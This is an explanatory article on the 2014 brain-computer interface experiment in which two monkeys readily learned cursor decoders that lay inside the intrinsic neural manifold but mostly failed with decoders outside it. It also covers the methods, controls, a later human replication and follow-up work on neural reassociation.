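# Brain-computer interface evidence that learning is constrained to an intrinsic neural manifold

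## Neural populations, decoders and the question of what a brain can learn

The activity of neurons in the motor cortex, a region at the brain's surface that helps to drive voluntary movement, rises and falls together in a limited number of ways. Neuroscientists represent this pattern as a low-dimensional surface, called the intrinsic manifold, that holds most of the variation the neurons share. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded neural activity directly into the movement of a cursor or device, so researchers can use one to test whether the manifold limits what an animal can learn. *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) reports such a test on two rhesus monkeys. Within hours the monkeys learned to steer a cursor with patterns of activity inside the manifold, but they made little progress when the task needed patterns outside it.

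### Neural space, and why activity fills so little of it

A neuron signals by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes. The spikes of two neurons can be counted over a short interval and plotted on a graph with one axis for each neuron. If one fires five spikes and the other fires three, the point (5, 3) represents the state of the pair during that interval. A third neuron adds a third axis. Ninety neurons give a point in a space with ninety axes, which can't be drawn but follows the same arithmetic. This space is called neural space, and the point traces a path through it as activity changes.

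Sadtler and colleagues worked with 85 to 91 such axes and counted spikes in 45-millisecond intervals. Strictly, each axis stood for a "unit", meaning all the pulses above a voltage threshold on one electrode, which can come from more than one cell.

Their illustration uses three neurons. Neurons 1 and 3 receive a common input, so they become active together. An indirect inhibitory connection links neurons 1 and 2, so one tends to be less active when the other is more active. If the common input made the activity of neurons 1 and 3 match exactly, the states (10, 4, 10) and (2, 9, 2) could occur, but (10, 4, 2) could not. Every state would lie on a plane where the first and third coordinates are equal, so the three neurons would have only two dimensions of activity. In real tissue the match is loose, so the states lie near the plane rather than exactly on it. Kalaska (2019), in *Emerging ideas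 and tools to study the emergent properties*, traces the correlations in motor cortex to the same two sources, inputs that neurons share and the synapses between them.

An empty region of neural space is ambiguous, though. The circuit may be unable to produce those patterns, or the animal may never have had a use for them. Similarly, someone who always bends the ring finger and the little finger together may be unable to separate them or may never have tried. Watching can't distinguish between these explanations, so the test is to give the person or animal a reason to try.

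### How factor analysis finds the shared dimensions

With ninety units, the sheet has to be found by calculation. Principal component analysis, the most familiar method, finds the direction in neural space along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. It does not distinguish variation that neurons share from variation private to one neuron, so a component can mostly reflect a single erratic cell.

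Factor analysis does make the distinction. It treats the spike counts as

u = μ + Λz + noise

where u is the list of counts, μ the list of averages, and z a much shorter list of hidden variables called factors, each with variance 1. The matrix Λ has one column per factor, and the column gives the weight of that factor on every neuron. With a single factor and weights of 2, −1 and 2, a rise of one in the factor lifts the expected counts of neurons 1 and 3 by two each and lowers that of neuron 2 by one. The noise is separate for each neuron.

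The covariance matrix of the counts is therefore ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal matrix of private variances. Because Ψ is diagonal, any covariance between two different neurons comes from the factors. In the example, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2 × 2 = 4, and neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 2 × (−1) = −2. The intrinsic manifold is the space that the columns of Λ span, which is a line for one factor, a plane for two, and a flat ten-dimensional subspace in the main experiments.

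The choice of method matters because random variability in each neuron's spiking can hide the structure that neurons share. *Population activity structure of excitatory and inhibitory neurons* therefore uses factor analysis for spike counts from single trials. To choose the number of factors, it fits models with different numbers of factors to part of the data and keeps the number that makes the held-out data most probable.

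A manifold estimated this way depends partly on the method used, because, as Kalaska points out, each method makes its own assumptions about the data and can miss structure that another would catch. The estimate also relies on ninety units, a tiny sample of a cortical area, but *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* found that recordings of a few tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant shared dimensions of a larger network. That evidence came from recordings in visual cortex and from simulations, so extending it to motor cortex is an inference.

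### What a brain-computer interface adds

When a monkey reaches for something, hundreds of thousands of neurons send signals towards the motor neurons of the spinal cord, and dozens of muscles then pull on a jointed limb that responds nonlinearly. Experimenters record only a small fraction of these neurons, often without knowing whether the recorded cells project to the spinal cord. If the animal improves with practice and a recorded neuron changes its firing, it is very hard to tell whether that change caused the improvement.

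Golub, Chase and colleagues (2016), in *Brain–computer interfaces for dissecting cognitive processes underlying sensorimotor control*, argue that a BCI removes this difficulty by construction. The experimenter chooses which neurons drive the cursor, records every one of them, and writes the rule from activity to movement. That rule is the decoder. A common form is

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ

where xₜ is the cursor's velocity at time step t and uₜ is the activity of the recorded units. The matrix A carries over part of the previous velocity, which smooths the motion. For a cursor on a flat screen and ninety units, B has two rows and ninety columns, and each column states how far an extra spike from that unit pushes the cursor sideways and up or down. To change the decoder, the experimenter changes the numbers in B. No such operation exists for an arm.

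The equation also gives the animal a lot of freedom, because it turns ninety numbers into two, and a huge range of activity patterns therefore produces exactly the same velocity. If we ignore that firing rates cannot be negative or grow without limit, then for almost any B, some patterns would send the cursor straight to the target. If a monkey fails with a new decoder, it probably did not find those patterns or could not produce them.

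In a BCI experiment, the experimenter knows exactly what changed at the output but much less about where in the brain the learning took place, because millions of neurons outside the recorded set still influence the ones inside it. Golub and colleagues also consider it an open question whether BCI control and natural reaching use the same neural mechanisms, though the two appear to share at least some brain areas.

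Most of the experiments use the centre-out task. In Sadtler and colleagues' version, the cursor starts at the middle of the screen, and a target appears at one of eight positions spaced 45 degrees apart on a circle around it. The cursor stays frozen for 300 milliseconds. The decoder then moves it, and the monkey has 7.5 seconds to bring it to the target for a drop of juice. The animal's arm rests in a loose restraint and hardly moves. The experimenters measure performance by the share of trials that succeed and the time taken to reach the target.

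Experimenters begin each session by fitting a baseline decoder that the animal can use immediately. In one procedure, the monkey first watches the cursor move automatically to the targets. Its motor cortex responds to the sight, and the experimenters fit the decoder by relating that activity to the velocity the monkey would presumably have intended. Monkeys using such a decoder reached a target in about one second. The experimenters can then switch to a different decoder without warning and see whether the animal's performance recovers.

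### What researchers expected before 2014

Early evidence suggested that animals have considerable control over their own neurons. In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), Eberhard Fetz gave monkeys a food pellet whenever a single cell in the motor region fired at a high rate, and usually let them see or hear the rate as it changed. After several training sessions, the monkeys could raise the firing rates of newly isolated cells by 50 to 500 percent. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* (Orsborn and Carmena, 2013) reviews later demonstrations in rats, monkeys and humans, with signals ranging from single cells to electrical activity at the scalp. Some of the experiments it cites separated a cell's firing from its usual role in movement.

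Controlling a cursor demands more of a neural population than raising one cell's firing rate, which leaves the activity of the other cells unconstrained. The most striking result came from Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*. They followed the same 15 neurons in one monkey and the same 10 in another, and held the decoder fixed for up to 19 days. Earlier laboratories had mostly refitted the decoder every day and recorded a shifting set of neurons, so an animal had to learn something new each day. With the fixed decoder and stable set of neurons, performance improved steadily, and after enough practice the monkeys were accurate from the first minutes of a session. One monkey also learned a second decoder alongside the first, and by the fourth day it succeeded on more than 97 percent of trials with either.

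They then shuffled a decoder that they had fitted to a monkey's reaching, using 41 neurons, and it could no longer predict where the limb was. The monkey still got 94 percent of trials right with the shuffled decoder from the third day to the eighth, taking two and a half seconds on average to reach the target.

If a brain can learn a scrambled decoder, perhaps it can learn any decoder. Sadtler and colleagues similarly write that the extensive learning in earlier BCI studies had raised the possibility that "most (or all)" new decoders could be learned. This was still an open hypothesis, and in late 2013 Orsborn and Carmena counted only a small number of studies that had addressed learning in BCIs at all.

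The shuffled-decoder result is weaker support for the hypothesis than it first appears. It comes from one group of neurons in one monkey, and the learning took days. More to the point, the analysis followed how each neuron's firing depended on the direction of movement, and did not ask whether the neurons had begun to vary together in new ways. Ganguly and Carmena themselves mention altered correlations between neurons only as a possibility. So the monkey may have produced patterns of joint activity that it had never produced before, or it may have found old patterns that happened to work. (Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on the paper, also questions how it measured the neurons' directional preferences under BCI control. That bears on what changed in the neurons and leaves the 94 percent untouched.)

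Some experiments also hinted that fast learning relies on existing patterns of neural activity. *Intracortical Brain-Machine Interfaces Advance Sensorimotor Neuroscience* (Schroeder and Chestek, 2016) reviews studies that changed the directions in which some units pushed the cursor, then gave monkeys several hundred trials to adapt. Most of the correction came from re-aiming. If the new decoder threw the cursor off by 45 degrees, the animal aimed about 40 degrees the other way. Individual units also changed their directional preferences, but this accounted for a much smaller part of the recovery. Re-aiming requires no new activity pattern, because the animal can use a familiar one for a different target.

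By 2013, monkeys had adapted quickly to mild decoder changes and slowly to at least one drastic change. Nobody had compared decoders that were equally disruptive at first but differed in whether they required activity patterns the neural population already tended to produce.

### Connections or geometry

The comparison also matters to a dispute about what explains thought and action. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the reflex physiologist Charles Sherrington, specific neurons and the connections between them explain cognition. On the Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield for his work on networks that compute collectively, the explanation lies in the spaces that population activity occupies and in movement within them. Individual connections come in only afterwards, to explain why the spaces have the shape they do. Both sides accept that populations consist of neurons, but they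 disagree about which description explains cognition. Because the Hopfieldian spaces are calculated from spike counts, a sceptic can dismiss them as a convenient picture of data that the neurons already account for. But such a picture should not predict which skills an animal will fail to acquire. If a manifold estimated at the start of a day does predict which decoders a monkey will learn by the end of it, researchers have at least learned something from the geometry that they did not put in, although a Sherringtonian can still answer that the connections produce both the manifold and the failures to learn.

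## The 2014 experiment: decoders inside and outside the manifold

Sadtler and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind. In each session they gave a monkey a new decoder that lay either within that day's manifold or partly outside it, and several hundred trials to learn it. At first, both kinds disrupted cursor control about equally.

### How a session ran

The two monkeys, J and L, were males aged seven and eight. Each had a 96-electrode array in the upper-arm area of primary motor cortex. J's array had been in place for 19 to 24 months and L's for 8 or 9. L's signals were less stable from day to day.

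Each day began with a calibration block of about 80 trials, used to estimate the manifold and fit the baseline decoder. Monkey J steered the cursor with the previous day's decoder on some days and only watched it move on others. The experimenters added the watching method because they worried that reusing an old decoder would carry effects over from day to day. Neither method worked well enough for monkey L, so L watched 16 trials and then took control of a cursor that could move only along the straight line through the target. Over the following trials, the experimenters refitted the decoder and gradually allowed more of the sideways movement until L had full control.

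Calibration yielded about 1,400 samples of activity, each 45 milliseconds long, so the manifold was estimated from roughly one minute of data.

J then did 400 trials with the baseline decoder and L did 250, both with success rates near 100 percent. The experimenters then switched to a new decoder without a pause or a cue. J did 600 trials with it and L did 400, and both finished with 200 more trials on the baseline decoder. On nearly all days, a monkey used only one new decoder. A computer randomized the order of the two kinds of new decoder for L, while the experimenters often alternated them from day to day for J.

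### From spikes to velocity in two stages

An ordinary decoder converts spike counts directly into cursor velocity. Sadtler and colleagues' decoder first converted the units' spike counts into ten factors, then converted the factors into velocity, so they could alter either step.

They first rescaled the counts so that every unit had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Factor analysis then supplied the weights Λ and the private variances Ψ. In the notation of Sadtler and colleagues, the best estimate of the factors, given the counts u, is

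ẑ = βu, where β = Λᵀ(ΛΛᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹

In the earlier example of one factor with weights of 2, −1 and 2, β is (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) if each neuron has a private variance of 1. If the counts differ from their averages by (2, −1, 2), the change that a rise of one in the factor would produce, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9. This is slightly below 1 because some of the change could be noise. If the counts differ by (1, 2, 0), the estimate is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Two neurons have become more active, but in a combination that the factor does not produce, so the cursor would not respond.

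The second stage was a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. At each time step, it predicts the cursor's velocity from the previous velocity, then corrects the prediction using the ten factors. A 2×10 matrix K sets how much each factor contributes to the horizontal and vertical parts of the correction. To fit the filter, the experimenters assumed that the monkey intended to move the cursor straight toward the target during calibration.

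With K held constant, the whole decoder reduces to the form given in the previous section:

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ, with B = K S β

From right to left, β turns the ninety or so counts into ten factors, the diagonal matrix S rescales each factor to a standard deviation of 1, and K turns the rescaled factors into a push on the cursor. Extracting the factors first seems to make the cursor little harder to control. Sadtler (2014) reports in *Investigating the Neural Basis of Learning Using Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a doctoral thesis with a longer account of the experiment, that monkey J could use a standard Kalman filter just as well as one with this extra stage.

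The two rows of B are directions in neural space that span a plane. Activity perpendicular to that plane does not affect the cursor. For the baseline decoder, the plane lies inside the manifold by construction.

### Two ways to scramble a decoder

To make a within-manifold perturbation, the experimenters shuffled the ten factors just before they entered the Kalman filter:

B_within = K P S β

P is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it reorders a list without changing its entries. If P swaps factors 3 and 7, a rise in factor 3 moves the cursor in the direction that a rise in factor 7 used to. The decoder's plane changes orientation but stays inside the manifold because the decoder still depends only on the same ten factors. The monkey can regain control by using familiar activity patterns for different movements.

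For an outside-manifold perturbation they shuffled the units instead, before the factor stage:

B_outside = K S β Q

Q is a permutation matrix with a row and a column for every unit. If Q swaps units 12 and 40, the count from unit 12 gets the weights that factor analysis found for unit 40, and vice versa. After many such swaps, the ten sums that reach the Kalman filter no longer follow how the units vary together. To produce a given set of ten values as strongly as before, unit 12 would have to take over unit 40's role in the joint pattern, and the other swapped units would have to change roles in the same way.

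Without the rescaling at the start, a quiet unit could have taken over the weights of a very active one. The monkey might then have had to drive that unit to rates it never normally reached, and a failure to learn would have had a trivial explanation. With every unit on the same scale, the new decoders required a new combination of firing rates, each within the range already seen for that unit.

### A three-neuron example

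Suppose three neurons only ever produce patterns of the form (a, a, b), where each number is a neuron's departure from its average activity. Neurons 1 and 2 rise and fall together, and neuron 3 varies on its own. The directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) span the manifold and can serve as its two factors. For simplicity, suppose the cursor moves along a line. A decoder is then one direction in neural space, whose components are the neurons' weights, and its output is the weighted sum of their activity.

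If the baseline decoder reads (1, 1, 0)/√2, the pattern (2, 2, 1) gives an output of 4/√2, or about 2.8. Swapping the two factors makes the decoder read (0, 0, 1), so the same pattern gives an output of 1 and the cursor moves too slowly. The monkey can correct this by producing (2, 2, 2.8), which still has the form (a, a, b). This only requires more activity from neuron 3, which has always varied independently of the other two.

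A decoder that reads (1, −1, 0)/√2 outputs (a − a)/√2, which is zero for every value of a and b, so none of the monkey's existing patterns move the cursor. To move it, the monkey must learn to activate neuron 1 independently of neuron 2.

The real outside-manifold decoders were less extreme than this, because shuffling the units rarely produces a direction perpendicular to everything the neurons already do. If we swap neurons 2 and 3 in the baseline decoder, it becomes (1, 0, 1)/√2, and the pattern (2, 2, 1) now gives 3/√2, or about 2.1. The new decoder direction tilts 30 degrees out of the manifold. Existing patterns still move the cursor, but a given amount of activity inside the manifold can move it at most 87 percent as far as it could if the decoder lay entirely inside. With ninety units and ten factors, many more dimensions lie outside the manifold, so the loss can be much greater.

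### Choosing decoders that were neither trivial nor hopeless

A random shuffle might barely affect the cursor or might leave the monkey without usable control of it, so the experimenters screened many candidates each day before choosing one.

The experimenters used a computer to check all 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten factors. They could not check every order of the ninety units, because there are more than 10¹⁰⁰, so they used a smaller set. For monkey J, they shuffled only the units whose activity varied most with the direction of the target, 39 on average, and drew six million shuffles at random. For monkey L, they divided the units into eleven groups, put the least responsive units in the eleventh, and shuffled the other ten groups as blocks.

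They then predicted how each candidate decoder would behave if the monkey's neural activity stayed the same. From the first 150 or 200 trials with the baseline decoder, they calculated the average activity pattern for each of the eight targets. Multiplying a pattern by a candidate's B gives the push that the old activity would produce through the new decoder. To pass, a candidate's push for every target had to have a speed within a set range and differ in direction from the baseline decoder's push by an angle within a set range. These limits varied between sessions, averaging about 0.7 to 5.5 millimetres per second for speed and 20 to 44 degrees for angle.

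Those speeds are low for a target 125 or 150 millimetres away, but each is only what one 45-millisecond step added, and the matrix A carried almost all of the previous velocity forward. About 22 steps fit into a second, so pushes of 5 millimetres per second in a constant direction could build up to roughly 110 millimetres per second in that time.

The screening also shows why the outside-manifold decoders must have partly overlapped the manifold. With a decoder perpendicular to the manifold, the baseline patterns would barely have moved the cursor, and the decoder would have fallen below the usual minimum speed. The angles between the planes also show this overlap. On average, a new decoder's plane was between about 40 and 80 degrees from the baseline plane, short of the 90 degrees that would make them perpendicular. Since the baseline plane lies inside the manifold, any new plane at less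 than 90 degrees to it must lie partly inside as well.

Because of this partial overlap, the monkeys always had some control over the cursor, so a failure to improve was not due to an animal giving up on an unresponsive cursor. But a modest improvement with an outside-manifold decoder does not prove that the monkey produced new activity patterns, because it may have made better use of the overlap. Because the decoders were screened, the comparison covers moderately disruptive decoders of each kind, not the average shuffle of ninety units.

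### What the monkeys learned

The experimenters wanted one number for each session that combined the share of successful trials with the time taken to reach the target. They divided the trials into blocks of 50 and rescaled both measures to a common unit, their standard deviation across blocks. Performance in any block is then a point on a graph with two axes. One arrow, L_max, runs from the first block with the new decoder to the average performance with the baseline decoder, and represents everything the monkey had lost. Another arrow, L, runs from the same first block to a later block. The score for that later block is

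(L · L_max) / |L_max|²

which is the fraction of the lost ground that the monkey had recovered. For example, suppose that the switch costs a monkey 3 units of success rate and adds 4 units of time. The full recovery is (3, −4), with a squared length of 25. If a later block has regained 2 units of success and 2 of time, its arrow is (2, −2). The score is (6 + 8)/25, or 0.56. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means a return to baseline performance.

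Each session's amount of learning was the score of its best block. Taking the best block tends to inflate the amount, since some blocks will be better than others by chance alone, but it does so for both kinds of decoder.

Both monkeys learned significantly more with the within-manifold decoders than with the outside-manifold ones. Each P value below is the probability of a difference at least this large if both kinds of decoder were equally easy to learn.

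| | Monkey J | Monkey L |
|---|---|---|
| Within-manifold sessions analysed | 28 | 14 |
| Outside-manifold sessions analysed | 39 | 15 |
| Difference in amount of learning | P < 10⁻⁶ | P < 10⁻³ |
| Difference in success-rate gain alone | P < 10⁻³ | P = 0.088 |
| Difference in time gain alone | P < 10⁻⁴ | P = 0.0014 |
| Difference in after-effect | P < 10⁻³ | P > 0.05 |

In the paper's example session with a within-manifold decoder, the monkey's success rate fell and its reaching times rose when the decoder was switched, and both then recovered. In the outside-manifold example, performance dropped and stayed down. Sadtler's thesis shows that the first session came from monkey J and the second from monkey L. The two sessions illustrate each outcome, but comparing the decoder types requires the full set of sessions within each monkey.

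The after-effects are a second kind of evidence. A monkey that has learned to compensate for a new decoder should keep compensating for a while after the baseline decoder returns, and so perform badly at first. This happened after within-manifold sessions. After outside-manifold sessions, the monkeys showed no such initial drop in performance, as expected if their neural activity had changed little.

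The difference in learning between the two kinds of decoder was present from the earliest sessions, and neither monkey got better at learning new decoders of either kind during the study. This makes it unlikely that the animals were developing a general skill at learning one type of shuffle.

### Other explanations for the difference

Sadtler and colleagues tested five ways the two kinds of decoder might have differed that had nothing to do with the manifold. They tested the simplest, that the outside-manifold decoders were harder to use from the start, by measuring the initial loss of performance as the length of L_max. This loss did not differ significantly between the two kinds in either monkey.

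The outside-manifold decoders were about as far from the baseline decoder as the within-manifold decoders were, so distance in neural space probably does not explain why they were harder to learn. Distance here is the average of two angles between a new decoder's plane and the baseline plane. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one plane and any line in the other, and the second is the angle between the lines perpendicular to those two within each plane. Both angles would have been zero if a new decoder had only rotated the cursor's movements on the screen, because its plane would have coincided with the baseline plane. They were not zero, so the monkeys could not have mastered the new decoders by aiming a fixed number of degrees to one side.

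Perhaps, then, the individual neurons had further to go. Learning often shifts a neuron's preferred direction, the direction of movement for which it fires most. To estimate the shift that each decoder demanded, the experimenters assumed that the monkey would aim for its old cursor velocities with the smallest possible change in activity. If u is the old pattern for a target and B′ the new decoder, the nearest pattern that does the job is

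u′ = u + B′ᵀ(B′B′ᵀ)⁻¹(B − B′)u

In the three-neuron example, the old pattern (2, 2, 1) and the decoder (1, 0, 1)/√2 give u′ = (2.5, 2, 1.5), which restores the output to 4/√2. The change is small for every neuron, but it breaks the rule that neurons 1 and 2 match. The calculation is a useful control because it ignores the manifold and measures how much each neuron would have to change if all of them could change freely. By that measure, the two kinds of decoder required equally large changes, yet the monkeys learned one kind much better than the other. This is the paper's best evidence that the difficulty lay in the joint pattern and not in how much single neurons had to change.

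For J, the within-manifold shuffles still altered the decoder within fewer dimensions of neural space than the outside-manifold shuffles did (ten, compared with 39 on average). J may therefore have had a larger space to search when learning the outside-manifold decoders. The experimenters introduced the block shuffles for L to remove this difference, since ten blocks have as many possible orders as ten factors. L still learned less with the outside-manifold decoders. The block shuffles matched only the number of decoders the experimenters could choose from, and L could not know which units belonged to which block. Even so, L's result makes the size of the search space a poor explanation for the whole effect.

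The experimenters also tested the remaining possibility, that the monkeys were moving their arms. If arm movements helped with one kind of decoder, the comparison would partly reflect ordinary motor behaviour. They tracked a light on the hand opposite the implanted side of the brain. The hand barely moved with either kind of decoder, and it moved far less than in a normal reaching task.

In the first three of these checks, the differences were not significant, which is weaker evidence than showing that two things are equal. The smallest P value across the three measures and two monkeys was 0.11. With 14 sessions against 15, the data from monkey L can't rule out a moderate mismatch. But a single mismatch of that size seems unlikely to explain the gap in learning, especially since the two monkeys' results agree.

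### How firm the result is

J's results are strong on every measure, but L's are mixed. L's success rate improved more with within-manifold decoders, and its after-effects differed in the expected direction, but neither difference was significant. L's combined score therefore depends mainly on the time taken to reach the target, for which the difference was clear. L also had about half as many sessions as J, so its data had less power to detect an effect.

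The experimenters ran 78 sessions with J and 31 with L, and excluded any in which the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new decoder. For J, this removed nine of 48 outside-manifold sessions but only two of 30 within-manifold sessions. The paper does not say why the monkeys stopped, but if J stopped because the decoder was too hard, the excluded sessions were mostly failures, and including them would have widened the gap in learning between the two types of decoder. For L, the paper lists 15 outside-manifold sessions run, one excluded and 15 analysed, but this discrepancy of one session is unlikely to change the conclusion.

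The 2014 experiment used only two monkeys, but a different group has now found the same contrast in people. According to *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026), from the Swanson School of Engineering, researchers at Yale and the Université de Montréal had volunteers steer an avatar through a virtual environment by changing their brain activity inside an MRI scanner. The volunteers adapted quickly to a new decoder inside their intrinsic manifold and made little progress with one outside it. The study, by Erica Busch and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026, according to SciTechDaily. An earlier version, *Accelerated learning of a noninvasive human brain-computer interface via manifold geometry*, says the team extracted the manifold with a data-diffusion process, which can follow curved surfaces. MRI tracks blood oxygen across large numbers of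 neurons, whereas the monkey experiment recorded spikes from ninety units, so the two manifolds are different objects. The agreement suggests that the contrast does not depend on one recording method or on factor analysis.

The 2014 result also helps explain why some patterns of neural activity are not seen. The monkeys could earn juice by producing patterns outside the manifold, but they mostly failed to do so within a single session. So those patterns were not missing just because the monkeys had no reason to produce them. The monkeys may still have needed more time. Sadtler and colleagues suggested that learning within the manifold uses the fast processes behind everyday motor adaptation, while learning outside it needs the slower processes behind new skills, and that several days of practice might help. Later experiments followed up on this suggestion.

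The experimenters used a flat, ten-dimensional manifold every day for consistency and checked the number of dimensions afterwards. They compared models with 2 to 30 factors, and the number that best predicted held-out data ranged from 4 to 16 across days, with an average of 9.8. On 78 of the 88 days, the ten-factor model came within one standard error of the best one. A few leading dimensions held most of the shared variation, so a somewhat different choice would probably have changed little.

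The true number of dimensions may well be higher. The estimate rose by smaller and smaller amounts as the experimenters included more data, and a richer task might have produced activity patterns that the centre-out task didn't require. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* raises the same concern about the field in general, because most experimental designs are themselves low-dimensional and may bias the recorded activity. Sadtler and colleagues answer that a wrong number would have shrunk the measured gap in learning between inside- and outside-manifold decoders. If they had used too few dimensions, some decoders labelled "outside" would really have been inside, and the monkeys would have learned them. If they had used too many, some labelled "inside" would really have been outside, and the monkeys would have failed to learn them. An underestimate could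 also explain why the monkeys readily learned a few of the outside-manifold decoders.

This reply addresses the number of dimensions but not the shape of the region that neural activity fills. A flat subspace extends without limit, but the activity of real neurons fills only a bounded region of it. A decoder can therefore lie inside the subspace and still require a combination of factors that the neurons never produce. A monkey using a "within-manifold" decoder may not already have the activity patterns it needs.

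The scores for within-manifold decoders varied widely, and the experimenters could explain only part of the variation. Monkey J learned more when the initial loss of performance was larger, with both kinds of decoder. Monkey L learned less when the initial loss was larger, but only with outside-manifold decoders. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that a hard decoder motivated J and frustrated L. L also learned less when the angle between the new plane and the baseline plane was larger, but the angle made no difference for J. The required change in preferred directions did not predict learning in either monkey. Later models in which learning occurs in the inputs to motor cortex offer an explanation for some of the remaining variation.

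For each target, Sadtler's thesis measures the angle in neural space between the old activity pattern and the nearest pattern that would work under the new decoder. In the first five trials to a target, performance suffered more when this angle was larger. By the last five trials with a within-manifold decoder, the monkeys had improved most on the targets with the largest angles, which were the ones the switch had disrupted most. With outside-manifold decoders, the angle also predicted the initial performance loss, but most of that loss remained after hundreds of trials.

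## How the monkeys learned decoders inside the manifold

The monkeys learned the within-manifold decoders but rarely regained their full speed. In one session, monkey J succeeded on 100 percent of trials with the baseline decoder, on 18 percent of the first 50 trials with the new decoder, and on 100 percent again in its best later block. J's average time to reach a target on successful trials went from 0.88 seconds to 3.73 and then to 1.88, still more than twice the baseline time. The manifold alone can't explain the remaining one-second delay, because a flat subspace is unbounded and so contains patterns that would have driven the cursor as fast as before.

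In *Learning by neural reassociation*, Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018) examined the monkeys' neural activity to explain how they learned. They combined the within-manifold sessions of monkeys J and L with sessions from a third monkey, N. Of these 53 sessions, they kept the 48 in which success rate and speed both improved significantly (27 from J, 11 from L and 10 from N), so their results describe successful learning. For each session, they compared the last 50 successful trials with the baseline decoder ("before learning") to the successful trials in the best block of 50 with the new decoder ("after learning").

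They also checked whether the manifold had shifted during learning. For each session, they calculated the share of the variance in activity that fell within the original ten dimensions after learning and divided it by the share before learning. This ratio was at least 90 percent in 33 of the 48 sessions and at least 74 percent in 47. So the monkeys' activity mostly stayed within the dimensions measured that morning, though in some sessions a noticeable part of it drifted out.

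### Three ways to regain control

Before the switch, each of the eight movement directions has its own cloud of activity patterns in the space of the ten factors. Together these clouds form the repertoire, the set of patterns the population produces. For cursor control to improve, at least some of the clouds must change. Golub and colleagues considered three ways this could happen, which they called realignment, rescaling and reassociation.

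Suppose there are only two factors, z₁ and z₂, and the cursor moves along a line. The baseline decoder outputs 2z₁ + z₂, and positive values move the cursor right. The monkey produces the pattern (3, −2) to move the cursor right, which gives an output of 4, and (−3, 2) to move it left, which gives −4. A within-manifold perturbation swaps the factors, so the output becomes z₁ + 2z₂. The old rightward pattern now gives 3 − 4 = −1, and the cursor moves slowly left.

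Under realignment, the monkey moves each cloud to wherever in the manifold the new decoder works best. The pattern (2, 3), for example, would give an output of 8. Realignment is the best strategy for controlling the cursor, but it requires patterns that the population has not been producing.

Under rescaling, the monkey turns each factor up or down to make up for its changed effect. People and monkeys do something similar with their arms when a display exaggerates or shrinks their movements. The monkey doubles factor 1, which now has half its former influence, and halves factor 2, which now has twice its former influence. The rightward pattern becomes (6, −1), so the population again has to produce a new pattern, and the output is 6 − 2 = 4, as it was at the start. The real shuffles also changed the direction in which each factor pushed the cursor, so rescaling could not have restored control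 this neatly.

In reassociation, the monkey learns no new patterns but swaps the movements it uses its two existing ones for, so it produces (−3, 2) when it wants to go right. The output is 1, so the cursor moves right at a quarter of its original speed.

### Turning each strategy into predicted activity

To compare these strategies with recordings, Golub and colleagues had to work out what activity each would produce in ten dimensions. They started from a measure of how useful a pattern is, which they called cursor progress:

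progress = e · Dz

Here z is the list of ten factors, D is the 2×10 matrix that turns them into a push on the cursor, and e is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the cursor to the target. (The real decoders also add a constant to the push.) Progress is the part of the push that goes towards the target, in millimetres per second.

For each strategy and each movement direction, they searched for the average pattern with the greatest progress under the new decoder. Each strategy limits the search to a different region. Progress is a weighted sum of the factors, and each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A standard optimization method can therefore find the best value in the whole region instead of stopping at a local maximum.

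For realignment, the search could use any pattern in the manifold that kept each unit's average spike count within its range across the eight directions before learning.

For reassociation, they calculated the monkey's old average patterns for 120 directions, three degrees apart, and allowed only those averages and mixtures of them. A weighted sum over such a region always reaches its maximum at a corner, and each corner is one of the old averages, so the prediction for each target is the old average that now pushes the cursor furthest towards it.

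To rescale, they multiplied factor i by |dᵢ| / |dᵢ′|, where dᵢ and dᵢ′ are that factor's columns of D in the baseline and new decoders. In the two-factor example, these multipliers are 2 and ½. They then searched the mixtures of the rescaled averages, with the same limits on firing.

Golub and colleagues centred each predicted cloud on the best average pattern. They took the spread around it from the clouds recorded before learning, drew random patterns, and rejected any that required a spike count outside a unit's observed range. None of the three predictions used neural activity recorded after learning. Even the realignment prediction kept every unit within its observed range, so limits on single neurons can't explain a failure to realign.

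### The repertoire barely changed

Their main measure of change compares distances between patterns:

repertoire change = ρ/ν − 1

For a pattern produced after learning, ρ is the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the patterns from before learning. The denominator ν is the average of the same distance for the earlier patterns. The full formula also includes a small correction for sample size. If earlier patterns are typically 2 units from their fifth-nearest neighbour and a later one is 3 units from its own, the score is 0.5. A score near 0 means the later pattern fits in among the earlier ones, a positive score suggests that the repertoire has shifted or expanded, and a negative score suggests that it has contracted. The distances are scaled by the spread of activity in each direction, so that dimensions with little variation count as much as those with a lot.

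The measure can miss a change in the repertoire, because a repertoire that shrinks and shifts at the same time can score 0. Golub and colleagues therefore also measured the spread of activity along the dimensions that each decoder reads, and checked whether a factor's variance changed when its effect on the cursor became stronger or weaker.

| | Realignment | Rescaling | Reassociation | Observed |
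|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repertoire | Expands | Expands | Stays the same | Almost unchanged |
| Where variance mainly grows | Along the new decoder | Along the baseline decoder | Nowhere | No significant growth along either |
| Factors that now push harder | Vary more | Vary less | Vary as before | No clear trend |

On repertoire change, the recordings did not differ significantly from the reassociation prediction (P = 0.55) but differed greatly from the realignment and rescaling predictions (P < 10⁻¹⁰). The tiny P values overstate the certainty, because the tests counted eight directions in each of 48 sessions as 384 separate cases, although they came from three animals. The pattern across the measures is more persuasive, because the realignment and rescaling predictions err in different ways.

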